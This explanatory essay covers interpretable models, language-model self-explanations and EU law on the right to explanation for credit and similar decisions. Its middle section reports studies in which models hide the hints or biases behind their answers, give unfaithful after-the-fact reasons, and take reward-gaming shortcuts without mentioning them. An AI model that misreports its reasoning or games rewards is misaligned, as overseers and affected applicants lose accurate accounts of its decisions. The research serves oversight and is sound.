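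The dilemma is a stronger objection to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model than to counterfactuals. "With an income of 52,000, we would have approved you" can be exactly true, even though a lender couldn't use that sentence to decide other applications. Rudin describes models with hundreds of grounds for refusal, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue accounts. An applicant needs to see only one ground that applied to her, and that short explanation is completely accurate.

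So an explanation can leave out most of a model without being wrong. Rudin's conclusion also depends on interpretable models being accurate enough to use. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Whether she is right depends partly on which models count as interpretable. The lender's old formula is one of them, but there are others.

### A scoring system

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. One of Rudin's examples estimates the chance that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives a point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, another for any arrest under a local ordinance, and another for being 18 to 24 at release. It takes away a point for being 40 or over. A table then converts the total into a risk:

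| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a risk of 26.9%.

Criminologists and doctors have long written such systems by hand, but a learning algorithm called RiskSLIM chose these points from data. It minimises

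average log loss + λ × (number of facts that carry points)

and allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10. With 20 candidate facts, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to assign the points, far too many to try one by one. Engineers could round the weights of an ordinary logistic regression instead, but Rudin reports that this tends to give inaccurate models. RiskSLIM uses methods from integer programming to find the best points, or nearly the best, within minutes when the number of facts is moderate.

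### A rule list

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
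3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for his twin sister. It also predicts arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences, and stops doing so on his 24th birthday. A defence lawyer could quickly spot both oddities and challenge them in court.

The algorithm behind the list, CORELS, minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and drops an unfinished list once it can prove that no way of completing it would beat the best list so far. When the search ends, the engineers have a proof that no other list made from the same candidate rules does better on the training data by this measure, whereas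 nobody can offer a comparable proof for the lender's network.

### An additive model with pairwise terms

A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a formula with a curve. Rudin's example is age. A linear model has to raise or lower the risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, whereas a curve can fall steeply through a person's twenties and then level off. A pairwise term adds a grid for two inputs whose effects depend on each other. For the lender, such a model could be

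score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt share) + f₃(years in job) + f₂₃(debt share, years in job)

Suppose the refused applicant's values give these points:

| Term | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | +1.0 |
| Income | 40,000 | 0.0 |
| Debt share | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Years in job | 2 | −0.2 |
| Debt share and years in job together | 0.5 and 2 | −0.5 |
| Total | | −0.6 |

The model captures the interaction between debt and years in the job that the old formula missed, and it shows that interaction in a separate row instead of dividing it between the two factors, as SHAP does. The applicant can also use the charts to see what would change the decision. If the curve for years in the job rises to +0.2 at three years and the joint penalty ends there, one more year would bring her score to 0.3 and get her the loan.

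The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that pairwise terms make additive models substantially more accurate while keeping them interpretable, but that these models are easy to interpret only if they are simple enough. For the lender's 20 inputs, a full model would have 20 curves and 190 grids, so its engineers would have to keep only the few grids that matter most. Caruana and colleagues exposed the asthma pattern with an additive model of this general kind.

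### The rule list against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues compared their method with COMPAS on ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida. Over ten splits into training and test sets, the rule lists were right for 66.5% of defendants on average and COMPAS for 66.0%. The results varied by about two percentage points from split to split, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. Yet COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and the rule list above uses only age, sex and prior offences.

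A short form is also less likely to contain mistakes. If staff enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three answers.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts need not accept secrecy, but it doesn't show that a short list of rules can replace a complex learned model. By Rudin's own account, COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. In a more relevant test on the same data, Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists performed as well as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

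Both COMPAS and the rule lists are also wrong about a third of the time. They may be equally accurate because nobody can predict arrests well from such facts, in which case a judge has reason to be wary of both. Both also have higher false positive rates for Black defendants, meaning that among people who are not arrested again, they wrongly flag a larger share of Black defendants than of others. Anyone can see from the rule list that prior offences matter, but that does not remove the disparity. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are purely predictive and unsuitable for making policy, because the models leave out causes and the consequences of different errors.

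Readability also does not determine which model to use. The formulas that Marx and colleagues found for the COMPAS data were all simple, yet they gave conflicting predictions for many people. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. That choice may decide the case of a defendant near the borderline, although he can at least read the chosen model and argue for another.

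### Why many good models may include a simple one

Rudin and her colleagues use the same variety to explain why simple, accurate models turn up so often. They call the collection of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Formally, it contains every model f in a class for which

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

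where L is the loss on the training data and θ is the extra loss that the engineer will tolerate. If the set is large, some of its members are probably simple.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates this with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 has at least a 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models for the same chance.

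Real figures are nowhere near these. The researchers estimated the share of good models among decision trees seven levels deep, and the shares they counted as large were around 10⁻³⁷ per cent. A model picked at random would practically never fall within so small a share. The argument therefore depends on how simple models are spread among the complex ones. Semenova and colleagues prove that good simple models exist if the set of good models is large and two other conditions hold: models that behave similarly must have similar losses, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. The proof relies mostly on the second condition, and the researchers accept that such conditions are usually hard to verify. In the proof, "simple" means only that a model comes from a smaller class, which may still contain models that nobody could read.

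They ran five standard learning algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 tabular datasets (data arranged in rows and columns, like the lender's records). Where the share of good models was largest, the algorithms' training results were within about 5% of each other. An engineer who sees several very different methods perform alike has reason to look for a simple model. But a gap of five percentage points would mean 500 more wrong decisions in 10,000 applications, so the engineer still has to find the simple model and test it.

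### Noise as a reason for simplicity

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning chance events that affect the outcome, such as an illness that makes a reliable borrower default or an inheritance that lets an unreliable one repay.

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of borrowers, and then chance reverses one outcome in five. Its error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its 0-1 loss, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Results on a limited set of loans therefore predict results on new loans less reliably. A flexible model fits the noise in its training data and does worse on the test loans, so a sensible engineer switches to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues showed on 19 datasets that a larger share of the models in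 the simpler class is good. They also found that a standard procedure for choosing the size of a decision tree picked smaller trees as they added noise.

The amount of data also matters. The noise term in the mathematical bound is divided by the number of examples, so a lender with data on ten million loans can use a more complex model than one with data on 5,000.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that the supposed conflict between accuracy and simplicity disappears for noisy outcomes but remains for tasks such as recognising objects. There is no randomness in whether a photograph contains a chair, so a complex model has a definite pattern to find. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) likewise suggests that simple models may not match the accuracy of complex ones when a complicated function produces noise-free labels.

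She held her view just as firmly in an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), where she said that data on loans, criminal risk and many health problems are too noisy to support complex models. She also described her early work on New York's power grid, where a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. After she switched to simple models, the power engineers could spot errors in the data, and the models became more accurate than any of the black boxes had been. Benchmarks that compare algorithms on fixed data cannot measure this advantage.

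### How much accuracy do simple models cost?

Some of the best evidence for Rudin's view comes from credit scoring. She says that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), found that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants were to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and that her own team won a prize with an additive model.

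Results vary much more across other kinds of tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using macro F1, which gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. However, logistic regression is among the most limited interpretable models, and a single decision tree scored 0.844 on the second dataset.

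The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new one. Leaderboards rank them by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. A 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). *TabAbax* (2026) published results in November in which linear models scored between 853 and 949 on classification and a foundation model with default settings scored 1,176. With that lead, the foundation model would be expected to beat the linear models on roughly 79% to 87% of datasets.

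This seems inconsistent with the idea that all methods perform equally well on tables. But Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model could gain a large lead through tiny improvements. The *TabAbax* team removed unpredictable tables from its model's training data and warns that the model may therefore do worse on noisy data with weak signals. Predictions about loans and reoffending rely on this kind of data.

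Additive models are a fairer test of Rudin's claim than linear ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, competitive with XGBoost and random forests, but its source is the documentation of the software that provides the method. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, no method was reliably ahead, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in choosing one, so the lender would have to try several. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

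When outcomes are noisy, simple models are probably slightly less accurate than opaque ones. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks in drug research in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited margin. Rudin is right that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, but "myth" is too strong if it suggests that simple models are normally just as accurate.

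Cynthia Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal is easier to defend, because regulators and customers could see how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model would lose in each case and judge whether that loss is acceptable.

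### Images, speech and free text

The methods above need inputs that already mean something, such as income or prior offences. A rule about the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray, or about a single moment in a sound recording, would be short but useless.

For images, Rudin's group builds prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with typical examples and adds up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

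But a prototype network still uses a neural network to compute the similarities, so a user can see that two heads counted as alike without knowing whether the match was based on shape, colour or lighting. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a neural network could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray. A prototype network that matches one lung to another might likewise be relying on traces of the scanner that took the images.

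Free text has a similar problem. If applicants send the lender a letter about their circumstances, a language model could turn each letter into a few yes-or-no facts for a scoring system. The clerk could then follow how the system scored the facts but not how the model got them from the letter, and a mistake in that earlier step could decide the case.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Even with ordinary tabular data, a model's type does not guarantee that people can understand it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the word "interpretability" covers several properties, and that a model may have some of them without the others.

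One is simulatability, meaning that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time. The lender's old formula and the four-line rule list meet this standard, but a linear model with 10,000 weights does not. Lipton points out that a very large linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree with 12 yes-or-no questions on each path has 4,096 endings. An applicant can easily follow the 12 answers that led to her refusal, but an auditor who wants to know which applicants would be refused has to study all the endings.

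A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense on its own. An additive model with 20 curves may have this property even if nobody can hold all the curves in mind. A three-term formula lacks it if one term is a risk score bought from a company that won't say how it calculates it. Even a clear weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise the risk of flu rather than lower it if the model leaves out facts such as old age, because people at high risk may be more likely to get vaccinated.

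Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. Linear models have it because engineers can prove that training leads to a single solution, but modern neural networks lack it. This property doesn't help an applicant understand a decision based on 10,000 weights, though it does mean that the decision didn't depend on a random seed.

Lipton treats post-hoc explanation as a separate approach, and notes that people explain their own decisions this way without revealing how their brains work. A lender that advertises an "interpretable" model should therefore say which property it means. The useful test for the refused applicant is whether a clerk can calculate −0.6 from her application on paper and explain what each step represents.

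## Language models that explain their own decisions

The lender could also give the whole application to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The reply might be "Refuse. Her debts take up half her income, and she has been in her job for only two years." This reads much like the clerk's answer, but the clerk was describing the calculation that produced −0.6. The language model produced its reasons the way it produces all its text, by choosing one likely token after another. Those reasons may or may not reflect what led to "Refuse".

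### Reasons written after the answer and before it

If the model gives its decision first and explains it when asked, the explanation cannot affect the decision. The model writes the explanation from the application, the word "Refuse" and a request for reasons, and an outsider could write a convincing explanation from the same material.

The model can also write out its reasoning before deciding, which researchers call chain of thought. Companies train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the written steps can influence the decision. But the application is still part of the input, so a fact in it can affect the decision without appearing in the steps.

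Training does not ensure that either kind of account is faithful. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which teaches it what reasons for refusing a loan usually sound like. Later training mostly rewards answers that people like or that turn out to be correct. Neither stage normally checks the stated reasons against the model's internal computation, and nobody can yet read that computation well enough to make the comparison.

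### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers rarely know what really caused a model's answer, so they often introduce a cause themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing details to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, these details systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

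Anthropic's 2025 study tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded only final answers made the models slightly more likely to mention the hints, but the improvement then stopped.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written hint made the model switch to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the chain of thought openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and a model's size hardly predicted it. The kind of hint also mattered:

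| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning openly relied on it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

A lender's files could easily contain the first kind of hint, for example a note that the same system refused the applicant last year.

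DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of disclosure. The scoring method alone can make a large difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For the professor hint, two of the methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the stricter method often classified it as not relying on his opinion.

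Published rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the further objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But even the most lenient of the three methods found no disclosure in about one in six cases.

### What the applicant gets to read

An applicant would normally see only the model's final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B gave 819 answers that followed a hint, and none of them mentioned it, although 93% of its chains of thought did.

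A word search is a crude test, and a long chain of thought is more likely to contain a given word than a short answer is. Still, a lender that shows applicants only the answer is probably leaving out the more informative text. The lender may not have that text, because the developers of many commercial models do not release the full reasoning.

Asking a model afterwards may not help explain its decision. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 50 requests for lists that almost always include one particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought telling it to avoid that item and giving a reason. This reduced the item's appearance from over 99% of each model's lists to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

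The researchers then asked the three models why the item was missing. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the models gave it in 1.0% to 17.9% of their replies. With milder reasons, the rates were 14.2% to 70.9%. Otherwise, the models offered unrelated explanations, such as a wish to cover different fields of science. Planted sentences are unlike a model's ordinary reasoning, so the rates may differ for ordinary reasoning. In this experiment, though, the text before the answer clearly influenced it, and the models' later explanations usually didn't mention that influence.

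### Tests on loans and hiring

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that nobody had planted. They asked seven models to make decisions about loans, job candidates and university applicants. To test each factor, they compared decisions on pairs of applications that differed, as far as possible, only in that factor. They counted a factor as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

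Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar applicants. In one pair of applications with identical debts and income, the model's chain of thought treated the debts as an insurmountable problem in the version it refused, but as outweighed by good credit in the version it approved. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The refused applicant would have read a relevant and accurate statement about her debts, but would not have learned that adding a sentence about religion to her application would have got her the loan.

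In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, typically by about three percentage points. Two models approved more loans when applications used formal language. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that an unmentioned influence is not necessarily improper, and that their edited applications may have differed in other ways. A third of the effects they report have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The religion result is much firmer, since a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

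A model's denial that a factor influenced its decision is not proof that the factor had no effect. Responses from Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and then described it as irrelevant to the loan. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that language models slightly preferred female applicants in immigration decisions, even though their responses stated that gender should not influence such decisions.

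In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each of 12 facts about a borrower makes repayment more likely, less likely or neither. They compared the replies with SHAP scores for the models' own predictions. The two matched on three to eight of the 12 facts, whereas guessing would match on four. The models were replying about each fact in general, not about a decision they had just made, and SHAP is an imperfect standard. It is therefore sensible to treat such statements as unverified claims, as *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does.

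### A test on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models listed up to five reasons for each answer and quoted a passage from the question for each reason. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

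That figure is less bad than it sounds, because if three symptoms all point to the same disease, deleting any one of them may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used all three. Deletions also turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than they turned right answers wrong, which the researchers took as another sign that the reasons were unfaithful. But the models had few wrong answers to correct, and their overall accuracy fell slightly.

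The results for hints are harder to explain away. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, while the other two models' almost never did. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that the study was small and used only multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about free-text diagnoses.

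*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that even when a model answers a clinical question correctly, the concepts it cites may not be the ones that determine its answer. Patients also cannot easily judge an explanation by reading it. In a separate part of Afolabi and colleagues' study, five doctors saw clear differences in quality between the three models' replies to patients, but ten laypeople rated them all about equally well.

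### When written reasoning is informative

These experiments mostly look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. They showed a second model one case, such as a patient's details, along with the first model's answer. The second model then had to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure was

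gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, the gains for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations improved predictions slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider would not have.

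However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. An average gain is useful to someone choosing between models, but the refused applicant cannot use it to work out whether her own explanation is one of the misleading ones.

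Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. Suppose a model has to add up a year of debt payments from hundreds of bank transactions. If it can do this only by writing down running totals, each total feeds into the next, so a mistake in March carries through to December, and an auditor can find it by reading the totals. Arcuschin and colleagues observe, however, that even when a model needs its written reasoning, that reasoning may leave out some of what the model used.

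A language model may not need to write out any reasoning to decide to refuse a loan. AlMarri and colleagues' models estimated the likelihood of repayment without doing so, and did modestly better than chance. An auditor can therefore trust the written arithmetic more than the judgement that follows it.

Training could make written reasoning more faithful. *Position* (2026) proposes rewarding models when their behaviour on altered inputs matches what their reasoning implies. But training can also make the reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty accidentally affected the written reasoning. Terms connected with shortcuts that game the training reward became 61% less frequent, while the share of such shortcuts that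 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

### How a lender can use the model's account

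People misreport their own reasons too, but the lender can test a model's stated reason by rerunning the model on an altered application. If the model's explanation cites the applicant's debts, the lender can lower her debt share from 0.5 to 0.3 and run the model again. It should run each version several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. If the model rejects the original in 18 of 20 runs and the altered version in only two, her debts affected the decision. If it still rejects the altered version in 17, the lender should not tell her that paying off debt would have got her the loan.

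The lender can also ask the model what would have changed the decision and test the reply in the same way. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often suggest changes that reverse their decisions. When the prompt guided the models with a rationale, their suggestions looked more like human reasoning but were less faithful.

A model's explanation can't show that an unmentioned factor had no effect on its decision. To test for an effect of religion, the lender has to change the applicant's religion across thousands of applications, because a gap of 3.7 percentage points would not show up in one person's case. Circuit tracing is too slow to replace such tests.

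Some lenders may instead keep their existing model and use a language model only to put the existing model's SHAP scores into sentences. They can then check each sentence against the scores, and they should, because *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a fluent but unfounded reason can be more persuasive than the correct one.

Even an unfaithful explanation can help an applicant find a mistake in her file if it states a figure she knows is wrong.

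## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

The law entitles the refused applicant to an explanation. In the United States, lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In the European Union, scholars argued for years over whether people had a right to an explanation of an automated decision, until the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that they do.

### A right that appeared only in the preamble

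The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Three of its articles require organisations that make certain automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for the information.

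Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

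That list does not include an explanation. Only Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation, which would let people ask why an algorithm had made a decision. They relied mainly on the phrase about meaningful information, and were more interested in the challenge this right posed for machine learning than in the legal details.

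Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of why a system reached a particular decision about them. In their view, it requires an organisation to explain only how its system works in general, such as which facts it uses and how heavily they count. The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation of individual decisions, but the final law mentions it only in a recital. Articles 13 and 14 also require organisations to inform people when they obtain the data, which is normally before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so the three writers argued that it should have the same meaning.

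The argument was weakest in its step from Articles 13 and 14 to Article 15, because a person can make an Article 15 request after a decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. An applicant who knows only that the lender considers income, debts and job history would struggle to contest the lender's decision. Wachter and her colleagues proposed that lawmakers close the gap they had found.

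### When a credit score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to determine who the decision-maker was before deciding what organisations must explain. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a German consumer failed to get credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, and asked SCHUFA about the logic behind it.

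Cases like this can leave a person unable to get an explanation, because the bank that makes the final decision doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency, which does know, can say that it made no decision. The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The court held, in wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

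This test depends on how the bank behaves, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out. The CJEU left it to the German court to establish whether the score had determined the refusal and whether a legal exception allowed such scoring. If a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, it clearly draws strongly on the score. The case is harder to judge if its staff approve three in ten of those people.

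### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered a dispute over the right to explanation that began with a phone contract costing €10 a month. A phone company refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that this was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data.

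The information the agency gave CK also suggested that her credit standing was very good. A court-appointed expert concluded that she needed the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the account.

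The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in their case. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The ruling decides the main dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, though only for the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers.

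The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, so the lender could not comply by sending the applicant its model's 12,301 parameters or a printout of 12,100 multiplications. The CJEU added that an organisation must explain a system however complex it is.

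It also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation telling CK to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in 2017, when they still believed that the law did not require them.

A counterfactual about a network like the lender's can be true and easy to understand without describing the principles the network applied, which the lender's engineers do not know. The CJEU said that a court "could" accept such information for profiling of this kind, so another court might ask for more. The CJEU also gave no general test of whether an explanation matches the calculation, but it did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described to CK.

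A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance.

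Confidential review of this kind addresses the problem of secrecy, but an authority that receives the parameters of the lender's model will understand them no better than the engineers do.

### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The GDPR right does not apply if a loan officer makes a real decision with the help of a score. The EU's 2024 AI Act fills much of this gap. Its *Article 86* lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, when it bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

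The right covers nearly all the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. After the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, it should therefore matter most for decisions that people make with a system's help. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not state this requirement, so courts will have to decide how much detail "main elements" requires.

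A deployer that buys its system needs information from the supplier, or provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

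Those two words may matter a great deal. A vendor could argue that its network has no such ability, so it has nothing to describe. The better reading is that the vendor would still have to make the output interpretable, but the article does not say how well a deployer must understand it, and it gives the applicant nothing. The lender in this case built its own network, so it is both provider and deployer and would write the instructions for its own staff.

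She cannot rely on either article yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the original proposal, the European Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until that rule applies, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The adopted amendment postpones the same rule, so this reasoning still holds.

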